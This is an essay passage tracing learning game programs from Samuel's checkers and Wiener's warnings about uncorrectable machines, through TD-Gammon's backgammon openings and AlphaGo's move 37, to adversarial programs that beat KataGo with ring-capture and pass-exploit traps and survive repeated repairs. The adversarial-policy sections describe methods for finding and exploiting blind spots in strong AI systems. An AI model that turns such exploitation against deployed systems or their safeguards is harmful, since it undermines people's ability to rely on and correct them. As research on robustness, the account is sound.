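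Wiener described Samuel's program loosely. In both the article and the book, he wrote that the machine scores the legal moves and plays the one with the highest score. This leaves out look-ahead search, on which much of the program's strength depended. Wiener also wrote that game-playing machines have little to do with John von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player prepares for the opponent's best reply. He preferred the example of Admiral Nelson, who took bold risks because he knew that his actual opponents were inexperienced. But as far ahead as it searched, Samuel's program did assume that the opponent would make the best reply, as judged by the program's own scoring.

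Wiener's learning machine stops between games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses. In the book's example, the relative importance of command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Samuel's program instead made its corrections during the game. This difference matters for Wiener's case because a program that learns directly from wins learns from the real goal, whereas Samuel's learned mostly from its own estimates, which could be wrong in ways he did not foresee.

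Wiener's argument about the endgame was better founded. He attributed the programs' clumsy endgame play to their use of the same strategy throughout the game, and suggested a separate search for a policy once few pieces remained. Samuel later took a similar step by using a separate set of signature tables for each phase of play.

A program's ability to beat its programmer at checkers does not show that he has lost control of it. Wiener claimed only that such programs escape "completely effective control", which is true but modest. Samuel's program ran slowly enough for him to step in, and he often did, so it was not an example of a machine that acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

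Chess was Wiener's weakest point. He wrote that learning machines already played "a fair amateur game" of chess, but he named no such program. In his later book, he called chess machines "comparatively poor things" that very seldom reached the level of a competent amateur. He did better when he repeated his friends' forecast that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. According to an annotated copy of his article, it took about 23 years.

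The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later accused Wiener of exaggerating what chess programs could do. He quoted another of Wiener's essays, "The Brain and the Machine", which said that chess machines would answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, defended Wiener in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, where Wiener warned that when the machines go wrong they "will go very wrong and commit absurdities". He also explained that Wiener was contrasting these weak programs with checkers programs, which Wiener said already played better than a master up to the end game.

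This defence helps Wiener on chess, but his exaggeration about checkers was worse. In 1966 the two contenders for the world title still won every game against Samuel's program. According to the University of Alberta page, the program "never lived up to the billing that it received", and the work left a false impression that checkers was a solved game, so researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25 years. Wiener's argument needed only a program that could surprise and outplay its author, and Samuel's program could do both. By describing the program as a master, Wiener made the danger seem closer than it was.

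### The dispute after 1960

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew partly out of lectures that Wiener gave at Yale in January 1962. It discusses the checkers program alongside the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which God contends with the Devil, one of his own creatures. Wiener asked whether any creator can play a serious game against something he has made, and offered Samuel's losses to the program as evidence that a limited creator can.

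The book also explains why checkers is an easy case. Wiener wrote that players can always tell whether somebody has won, even when they are unsure how to win. A machine can learn any task that has such a clear test of success. The croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, has no such test, so a machine has nothing to learn. War and business fall in between because people can turn them into games with definite rules, but those rules may leave out what matters. Checkers therefore supports Wiener's claims about unforeseen strategy much better than his claims about mistaken purposes, for which he relied on fables and a hypothetical war.

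In the book, Wiener wrote that the designers of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step of the process for which they design it, although he had argued since 1960 that the makers of learning machines cannot do this. He also made a more practical proposal, that people should be able to check a machine and correct it while it runs. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting course as they go, and he thought the risk of catastrophe much greater when a machine does all the checking and nobody can inspect it until the end. He said he would hate to ride in the first car to steer itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle with which he could take over. He was less impressed by fail-safe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised.

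The public argument was cruder. According to Pessimists Archive, newspapers presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 with a headline that IBM experts saw no threat from electronic brains. Samuel worked for IBM, which had an interest in reassuring its customers, though he knew far more than Wiener about how the program worked. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and said its aim was to find ways to give machines the problems that people ought, in all justice, to hand over to them.

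Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, offered another reply in the same issue of U.S. News & World Report as Wiener's interview. He said the computer was no more at fault than a knife, and that nobody would ban knives because people can kill with them. Like Samuel's argument, the comparison places responsibility on people rather than the machine. It fits a learning program less well, because such a program can change with use in ways its owner cannot follow.

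In the interview, Wiener saw a definite danger of machines getting the upper hand, which he blamed on intellectual laziness. If people let machines become smarter than they are, he said, the result would be suicide and not assassination. A machine may give people what they ask for, but "it won't tell you what to ask for". He wanted the military to keep using computers, but with systems that would show what happens if someone pushes the button in many different circumstances and, above all, when not to push it.

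Samuel returned to the subject in March 1981, when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on a paper Wiener had written in 1952. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he found it very difficult to write a satisfactory review. He praised the paper as level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought these fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress.

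This is a fair criticism of Wiener's statement that the rule of machines was coming nearer. It is weaker against his warning about purposes, which applied only to machines that people cannot correct in time. The general benefits of computing don't show that such machines would be safe.

Samuel also picked out a sentence from the 1952 paper that he considered still valid in 1981, although computers had become far more complex. In it Wiener denied that the danger lay in a machine's independent will and called it "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel contrasted this sentence with Wiener's later writings, but Wiener's remark about suicide and assassination, made a few weeks before he died, expresses much the same view.

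## TD-Gammon and the backgammon openings

In the early 1990s, IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro succeeded by starting from a random network, an approach Samuel had set aside in 1959. His program, TD-Gammon, learned backgammon by playing against itself. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reported that the program played almost as well as the best human players, who had changed some of their opening moves because of it.

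In backgammon, two players roll two dice to move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. The first player to take all their checkers off the end wins. A player who lands on a lone opposing checker, called a blot, hits it and sends it back to the start of its route. A player cannot land on a point where the opponent has two or more checkers, so players try to build walls of such points. A win is called a gammon and counts double if the loser has not taken any checkers off.

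The dice make deep search impractical. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the possibilities by several hundred, compared with 8 to 10 in checkers. A strong program has to judge positions well without looking far ahead.

### How each estimate moves towards the next

TD-Gammon's evaluation function is a neural network whose inputs include the number of checkers each side has on each point. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The network uses these numbers to estimate each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a gammon. The program scores the position each legal move would produce and plays the move with the best expected result.

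The weights start out random, so the first estimates mean nothing. After each move, the program adjusts the weights to bring its earlier estimates closer to the new one. The rule is called TD(λ):

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k), summed from k = 1 to k = t

- t numbers the positions in a game, and k runs over the positions up to t.
- w(t) stands for the network's weights at position t.
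- Y(t) is the estimate for position t. For simplicity, let it be White's chance of winning.
- α is the learning rate, a small constant that limits each change.
- ∇Y(k), the gradient, records how fast the estimate for position k would rise if each weight rose.
- λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. At 0 only the current estimate changes, and at 1 the correction reaches back to the start of the game without fading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives TD-Gammon's value as 0.7.

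Take a single weight of 0.300, with α at 0.1 and λ at 0.7. The network gives White a 50% chance in the first position, 55% in the second and 65% in the third. Suppose that a small rise in the weight raises the first estimate by 0.4 times as much and the second by 0.5 times as much. Then

change in weight = 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.55) × (0.7 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.0078

The weight becomes 0.3078. This raises the first estimate from 0.50 to about 0.503 and the second from 0.55 to about 0.554, so both move slightly towards 0.65.

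When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate. If White has won and the last estimate was 0.9, the error is 0.1. Over many games, information about the results spreads back from the final positions to earlier ones. Unlike Samuel's program, which relied on delta and a fixed piece count, TD-Gammon learned from who won.

### From random play to near-parity

In the first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the positions of the checkers and no advice on good play. With random moves on both sides, games could last thousands of turns instead of the usual 50 or 60. He was surprised that the network learned much at all. Within a few thousand games it was hitting blots, playing safe and building points. Later it learned that the value of a point depends on the rest of the board. The 7 point, for example, is a useful block early in the game but a liability once the player's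 other checkers have all passed it.

After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had trained on expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. The weights of some hidden units formed patterns that roughly matched features a human designer might have chosen, whereas Samuel had never got a program to find its own features.

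Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the inputs, and every numbered version of TD-Gammon used them. Pollack and Blair's *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* lists among these features whether a player had a prime (a wall of consecutive points), how likely the opponent was to hit a blot, and how likely a checker was to escape from behind a wall. Version 2.0 also had more training and a short search covering its own move and the opponent's reply. Version 2.1 trained on about 1.5 million games.

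| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | Leading players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Robertie, a former world champion, trailed version 2.1 until the last game of their 40-game match. That is too few games to separate skill from luck, so expert analysis of the moves is better evidence. Robertie judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players, and the best earlier commercial program to be 0.66 points per game behind them. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of the games and considered the program's positional judgement far better than his own, though he could still outplay it in technical positions that a person can calculate.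 Samuel's explanation of his own defeats therefore does not fit TD-Gammon, whose advantage lay in judgement.

### Slotting and splitting

Players number the points from their own side, so their checkers travel from the 24 point down to the 1 point and then off. The last six points are the home board. Each player begins with two checkers on the 24 point and the rest on the 13, 8 and 6 points. The disputed opening rolls are 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. With all three, players usually use the larger number to bring a checker down from the 13 point, and the question is how to play the 1.

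Slotting moves a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, leaving it there alone as a blot. The 5 point is the best point to hold early because it blocks the opponent's back checkers and makes it harder for a hit checker to re-enter. The player hopes to add a second checker on the next turn, but 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the blot and set it back 20 spaces. Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, counts 28 rolls that cover the blot after an opening 2-1 if the opponent misses. The gamble succeeds about 45% of the time (21/36 × 28/36), ignoring anything else the opponent does.

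Splitting instead moves one of the two back checkers from the 24 point to the 23 point. The opponent gains little by hitting a checker that has moved only one point. The separated checkers cover more of the opponent's side of the board and have more ways to form an anchor, a safe point in the opponent's territory. The player gives up an early chance at the 5 point in return for less risk.

Tesauro wrote that experts had slotted almost universally for 30 years. In 1992 Robertie published an article on TD-Gammon in the magazine *Inside Backgammon*, including an analysis in which splitting did better. A few top players tried splitting and won tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, nearly all experts split and the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

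Splitting, though, had been the accepted play with 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s, according to Robertie's *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (2006). Slotting took over when a new generation, including many chess players, began winning with a style that favored building walls over racing. TD-Gammon brought back the older play. The change was also less complete among online players than Tesauro's account of tournaments suggests. Keith sampled about 2,500 openings for each roll, mostly by advanced players and experts on an internet server between 1994 and 2004. The players in his sample still slotted 36% of the time with 2-1, 20% with 4-1 and 24% with 5-1.

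### Playing the positions out

The analysis in Robertie's article was a rollout. Starting from the position after each candidate move, the program plays both sides to the end of the game thousands of times with different dice. The average result estimates the position's equity, the number of points a player can expect to win or lose from it.

A rollout checks the network's evaluation of a move against the results of games played from the resulting position, but the same program plays those games. If it plays badly in the positions that one move tends to produce, the rollout will undervalue that move. Slotting leads more often than splitting to back games, in which a player who has fallen behind holds points in the opponent's home board and waits for a late hit. Robertie recalled that the programs of the time played back games "horribly", and some top players wondered whether this explained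 why the program favored splitting. *Opening Rolls*, an early online discussion, gave the same warning. Self-play may have made the problem worse, because the program always played the move it rated highest. Once it rated splitting higher, it would have trained on few games that followed a slot.

The doubters were partly right, because later programs' estimates for slotting rose as the programs improved at back games. *Rollouts of Opening Moves* gives results from GNU Backgammon, which played out each leading candidate 46,656 times. These rollouts leave out the doubling cube, which lets players raise the stakes during a game, but eXtreme Gammon's *Opening in unlimited game (no Jacoby)* includes it.

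| Opening roll | GNU Backgammon, 2006 | eXtreme Gammon, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | slot better by 0.004 points | slot better by 0.008 points |
| 4-1 | split better by 0.009 points | split better by 0.007 points |
| 5-1 | split better by 0.009 points | split better by 0.020 points |

By this evidence, TD-Gammon chose the wrong play for 2-1 and the right one for 5-1. Its choice for 4-1 was probably right too, though eXtreme Gammon's figure for that roll is within the margin of error. All the gaps are small, so the experts who slotted had been giving up very little. For comparison, an opening 3-1, which makes the 5 point immediately, is worth 0.167 points in the GNU Backgammon rollouts.

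TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than any gap in the table. Tesauro explained that the program could still choose well because the positions it compares on a given turn are similar, so their errors are also similar and mostly cancel. The errors cancel less well if one move leads to a kind of game the program misjudges, as slotting may have done.

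The program gave equities without reasons, so players had to work out the reasons afterwards. According to Robertie, whether to split or slot depends on where the other checker lands. With 4-1 it lands on the 9 point, and 30 of the 36 possible next rolls then make a good blocking point, so the player doesn't need to take risks. This would make 4-1 the clearest case for splitting, and he wrote that slotting was wrong there by a substantial margin. But GNU Backgammon found exactly the same gap between the two plays for 4-1 as for 5-1, where he considered the choice close.

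Tesauro's other, more dramatic example came from the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, the world's highest-rated player, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon chose half of the same play but used the other two 4s to move two checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point, giving up what players regarded as the better anchor. Its rollout rated this play better by nearly a tenth of a point, and Tesauro wrote that experts were coming to value the 17 point more highly.

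### How much did backgammon do?

Pollack and Blair, computer scientists at Brandeis University, argued that Tesauro's learning method was not essential to his success. They trained a network with 20 hidden units by hill-climbing, which uses neither the TD rule nor gradients. They started with a champion whose 3,980 weights were all zero, added random noise to make a challenger, and had the two play pairs of games with the same dice and the order of play reversed. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. They later raised the standard to five out of six and then seven out of eight.

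After 100,000 rounds, Pollack and Blair's champion network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Their best networks won about 45%, which they believed roughly matched Tesauro's early networks, though not the later TD-Gammon. They attributed this success to self-play, in which the opponent improves along with the learner, and to backgammon itself. In a game without dice, a program playing itself may repeat a narrow range of positions or settle into endless draws. Backgammon has no draws, the dice keep producing new positions, and a lucky roll can turn a game around until late in play. Tesauro had already named several of these advantages.

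In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) replied to Pollack and Blair by testing his 1992 networks against Pubeval. The network with 20 hidden units won 56% of its games and the one with 40 won 60%, while Pollack and Blair's had won 40–45%. Tesauro estimated the gap between their result and his 56% at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, his network won only 41%, and its weights stayed so small that it in effect computed a simple weighted sum. He suspected that hill-climbing had failed to learn how the value of one feature depends on others.

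Tesauro's figures refute the claim that the two methods produced equally strong players. They don't contradict the finding that a very crude method makes considerable progress in backgammon, which he called surprising. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* supports Pollack and Blair on this point, reporting that nobody had come close to repeating TD-Gammon's success in another game. But self-play doesn't guarantee strong play even in backgammon. According to *PureTD* (2026), two recent programs reached superhuman strength through self-play, while others stopped improving and their developers trained them on GNU Backgammon's evaluations instead.

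### Which reading fits the split

The preference for splitting is poorly described as unexpected generalisation, because every training game began from the same opening position and the program was not applying what it had learned to unfamiliar conditions.

The argument that TD-Gammon's opening preference was a product of its specification rests mainly on the hand-made features, which came from human experts. But experts who knew the same concepts preferred to slot, while the program preferred to split. The features defined what the program measured, and the games it played determined how much each measurement counted. Nobody could have found the preference for splitting by reading what Tesauro wrote. Pollack and Blair's account helps explain why the program could learn backgammon at all, but it does not show that Tesauro determined the opening preference.

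TD-Gammon's opening play is best described as modestly original. The program did not invent the split, but it rated the split above the slot when nearly all experts preferred the slot, and later programs support that rating for two of the three rolls. Its play in Sylvester's position is more likely to be new, since Tesauro found it hard to imagine a good human player choosing it. The evidence that this play was also better comes from a rollout by TD-Gammon itself.

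## Go: move 37 and the blind spots found later

TD-Gammon judged positions well enough that it hardly needed to search. Go requires similar judgement, but for another two decades the best Go programs only reached the level of strong amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game became the standard example of machine creativity. Six years later, researchers beat a much stronger Go program using a strategy so poor that amateurs could defeat it.

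In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. Players have about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can't search every possible sequence. Counting stones doesn't help much in judging who is ahead, because the two sides usually have nearly the same number.

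### From human games to self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Training started with a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. The network learned to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an internet server. In positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time.

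The team then copied this network and improved the copy through self-play. The copy received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and no reward before the game ended. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself so that it would not learn to beat only its latest version. Without any search, it won more than 80% of its games against the original.

AlphaGo evaluated positions with a value network, which estimated who would win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same winner. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each.

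DeepMind gave AlphaGo much less explicit knowledge of the game than Samuel had given his checkers program. The networks' inputs were mostly plain facts about the board, such as the number of empty points next to a group, plus a test for one basic capturing sequence called a ladder. The human games the networks trained on contained far more knowledge, which nobody had to put into words.

AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin of victory, so winning by half a point was as good as winning by fifty. The blogger Lantz recalled that some of its moves against Lee looked slack for this reason. Human players judge a game by counting points, and they expected a leading player to protect the margin. AlphaGo had no incentive to do so, and its slack moves followed directly from the reward DeepMind had specified.

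### How the search can choose an unlikely move

AlphaGo combined its networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible moves by running thousands of simulated lines of play. Each simulation starts from the current position. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

- Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
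- P is the move's prior, the probability that the policy network gave it before any search.
- N is the number of simulations that have tried this move, and the total counts visits to all the moves available in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. It was 5 in the match against Fan Hui.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo's value network evaluates the position, and a fast, cruder policy plays both sides from there to the end of the game. AlphaGo averages the network's estimate with the result of that game and uses the average to update Q for every move along the line. After the search, it plays the move with the most visits.

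Suppose the policy network gives a natural move a prior of 0.5 and an odd one a prior of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. This example ignores all other moves. Both moves start with a Q of 0. The natural move leads to even positions, so its Q stays at 0, but each time the search tries the odd move, the result is 0.10, equivalent to a 55% chance of winning.

| Visits to natural move | Visits to odd move | Natural move's total | Odd move's total | Next simulation tries |
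|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.0050 | natural move |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.0353 | 0.0354 | odd move |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.0354 | 0.1177 | odd move |
| 5,000 | 5,001 | 0.0500 | 0.1000 | odd move |

The search does not try the odd move in the first 5,000 simulations. The natural move's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate, until the odd move's tiny bonus is slightly larger. The search then tries the odd move, and one simulation is enough to show that its value is higher, so it receives all the following simulations. After about 10,000 simulations in total, the odd move has more visits than the natural move, so AlphaGo would play it if the search stopped there.

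A low prior therefore delays consideration of a move without ruling it out, whereas Samuel's later checkers program could permanently discard a sacrifice after a brief search. But the delay matters when time is short. If the odd move's first result had been misleadingly bad, the search might not have returned to it before the program had to play.

The priors came from the network trained on human games, although the self-play version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo did better this way, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. Human games thus largely determined which moves the search considered first, and self-play strongly influenced which one it chose.

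AlphaGo had changed somewhat by the time it played Lee, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its networks were larger and had trained for longer. The value network learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, had played against itself, rather than from games played by the policy network alone. The team repeated this step several times, so better play produced better evaluations, which produced better play.

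### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. On move 37 it left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played elsewhere, diagonally next to a lone white stone and on the side nearer the centre. Players call this a shoulder hit, a common way to limit an opponent's territory. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, one line further in than usual. The usual objection to playing there is that it lets the opponent take too much territory between the stone and the edge.

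Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalled that professional commentators at first took move 37 for a mistake. One of them checked his screens for an error before remarking that it looked like an original move, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, quoted a Wired report in which Fan Hui, who had lost to the program five months earlier, said, "It's not a human move." Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

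These reactions show that even experts did not foresee the move, but they are weaker evidence that it was good. Samuel and Nealey had both admired a checkers move that turned out to be a blunder, and in 2016 nobody in the room could judge Go better than the program.

### What the 1 in 10,000 measured

After the match, Google announced that there had been a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing move 37. Fan Hui explained that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. In the published design, the policy network trained on human games makes such estimates. The figure is therefore a prediction of how often players like those in the training data would choose the move. It does not measure how likely AlphaGo was to play the move or how good the move was.

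The estimate is also rough. The published network failed to predict the human move 43% of the time, and its training games came from an internet server rather than from matches between leading professionals. Tiny probabilities are also common, because most positions have hundreds of legal moves and no sensible player would make nearly any of them. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Google Arts & Culture that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but that a creative move must also be effective.

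AlphaGo chose move 37 even though its policy network rated the move unlikely. The network's output was a prior in a formula where a low value counted against the move, and nothing in AlphaGo's reward encouraged it to surprise anyone. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a reposted magazine article from Seoul, misdescribes this when it says the machine knew the move would make no sense to the people watching and played it anyway.

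### Human data, self-play or search?

The Nature paper appeared in January 2016, before the match against Lee, so it does not record how the search reached move 37, but the program's design allows some inferences. Human games are the least likely source of the preference for the move, since the network trained on them gave it a very low probability. The search had to run long enough to try the move. It then evaluated the move using the value network, which had learned from self-play, and quick simulated games, whose moves imitated human ones.

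Human games shaped the priors of the AlphaGo version that beat Lee and were the starting point for its self-play, so Fan Hui overstated the program's independence when he told Google Arts & Culture that human tradition, theory and teaching did not weigh on its decisions. His description fits AlphaGo Zero better, because that program began with random play and learned without any human games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

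Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually preferred previously unknown variations. A comparison network trained on human games predicted human moves better but was a much weaker player. AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. The team still specified the rules, the scoring method, the board's symmetries and the form of the network and search, but none of these favors one corner sequence over another.

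Later programs offer a more direct test of where move 37 came from. KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25% before it does any search, whereas AlphaGo needed a long search to find it. The move is therefore an ordinary candidate for a network trained on self-play, though a very unlikely one for a network trained on human games. Search still matters, because KataGo's policy network learns to imitate the results of the program's own earlier searches.

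### Later verdicts on moves 37 and 78

Move 37 has held up well. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same shoulder hit after first exchanging one other pair of moves. But modern engines' estimates of who is winning barely change over this move and the next few. Lee replied well, and both players had other moves that were about as good.

This makes it hard to accept Hassabis's claim that the move proved decisive because the stone stood in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. A stone can be useful without winning the game. Move 37 meets the definition of originality used here, since it was good, new to experts, and not something the program's designers could have suggested. But it was one of several good moves, and it is more famous than its effect on the game deserves. Hassabis now sets a higher bar for true invention: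 devising a game as deep as Go.

Lee won the fourth game with the help of his 78th move, a wedge between black stones that became known as the Touch of God. The London Review of Books (2016) called it a moment of apparently inexplicable intuition and probably the most talked-about move in the history of Go. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

Later analysts have rated Lee's move less highly. Black had a correct answer, a threat to capture the stone from below, which some commentators found at the time but AlphaGo missed. In 2018 a Go player gave the position to an early network from Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. The program's search never tried Lee's move in about five million simulations. When the player followed the original game for a few more moves and then let the program finish it for both sides, Black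 won.

The wedge was therefore unsound against best play but worked very well against AlphaGo. Because AlphaGo gave the move a low prior, its search may have barely explored it, leaving the program poorly prepared for the positions that followed. Lee found this gap himself during the match. A few years later, researchers trained programs to look for such gaps.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

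Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacking program started from random weights and trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

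The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are as good as dead and remove them, but KataGo had trained under rules for computer play that leave every stone on the board. Under these rules, KataGo's territory didn't count because the adversary had scattered a few doomed stones through it, so when KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points.

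KataGo passed in a losing position even though the same rules had applied throughout its training, which is a reason not to dismiss the loss as a technicality. The team stopped such passes by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the attack against the protected version of KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to save the stones.

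This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of its games against unprotected KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting the team judged to be well beyond the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

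The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use the trap without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the trap against several other strong programs.

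Pelrine's success shows that the trap is a general idea a person can understand, not just a sequence of moves that happens to confuse one network. The trap is also arguably original, since professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo since 2019 and, to the team's knowledge, nobody had exploited this weakness. The researchers had set out to find a weakness but did not know what it would be.

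KataGo's blunder is better described as unexpected generalisation. In training, it had learned to judge whether groups of stones would survive, but this judgement failed on groups that formed rings. The blunder was not specification gaming, because KataGo was losing by the same standard it had been trained on. KataGo was also not pursuing a different goal, since it was still choosing moves to win but was badly wrong about which ones would.

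### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new KataGo network that used little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different version of the same trap.

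In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three kinds of repair. The first was already in use and had grown as players contributed new examples. The second was a nine-round arms race in which they trained KataGo to withstand the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. In the third, they replaced KataGo's usual convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

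| KataGo version | Repair | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | training on ring positions | adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | more of the same | adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | more of the same | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | positions from both newer attacks added | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
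| After the arms race | nine rounds of training | long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| After the arms race | nine rounds of training | ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |

The amount of search and the effort put into each attack differ, so the percentages can't be used to rank the repairs. Every version in the table could beat the best humans in ordinary play.

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones and would need to capture one in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position blocks the recapture. The blunder is odd because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its inputs marked the moves that the rule made illegal. The sequence would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

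The final KataGo network in the arms race beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. A new adversary, which had no access to the intermediate versions, then beat it with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. The successful attacks differed in the size and shape of the ring and of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can learn to escape one ring and then escape the others. KataGo seems to have learned each variant more or less separately.

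The defences helped somewhat. Tseng and colleagues found the program from the arms race harder to attack than the original when it searched deeply, and the later attacks on KataGo's official versions did not regain the original win rate. More training of this kind might eventually make attacks too difficult to be worthwhile. But Go should have been an easy place for defences to succeed, because the choice of moves is narrow, the weakness was known and the program was already far better than any human.

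The vision transformer reached professional strength and also lost to ring attacks, so convolutional networks are not the cause. The team suspected self-play. A program that plays only opponents with its own strengths and habits may never encounter the positions it misjudges. Backgammon players had raised a similar worry about TD-Gammon, which rarely practised the positions that followed a slot once it preferred splitting. In 2016 DeepMind had varied AlphaGo's opponents by using earlier versions of the program, but those versions may have shared its blind spots.

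The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack by Timbers and colleagues that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's more general successor, when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

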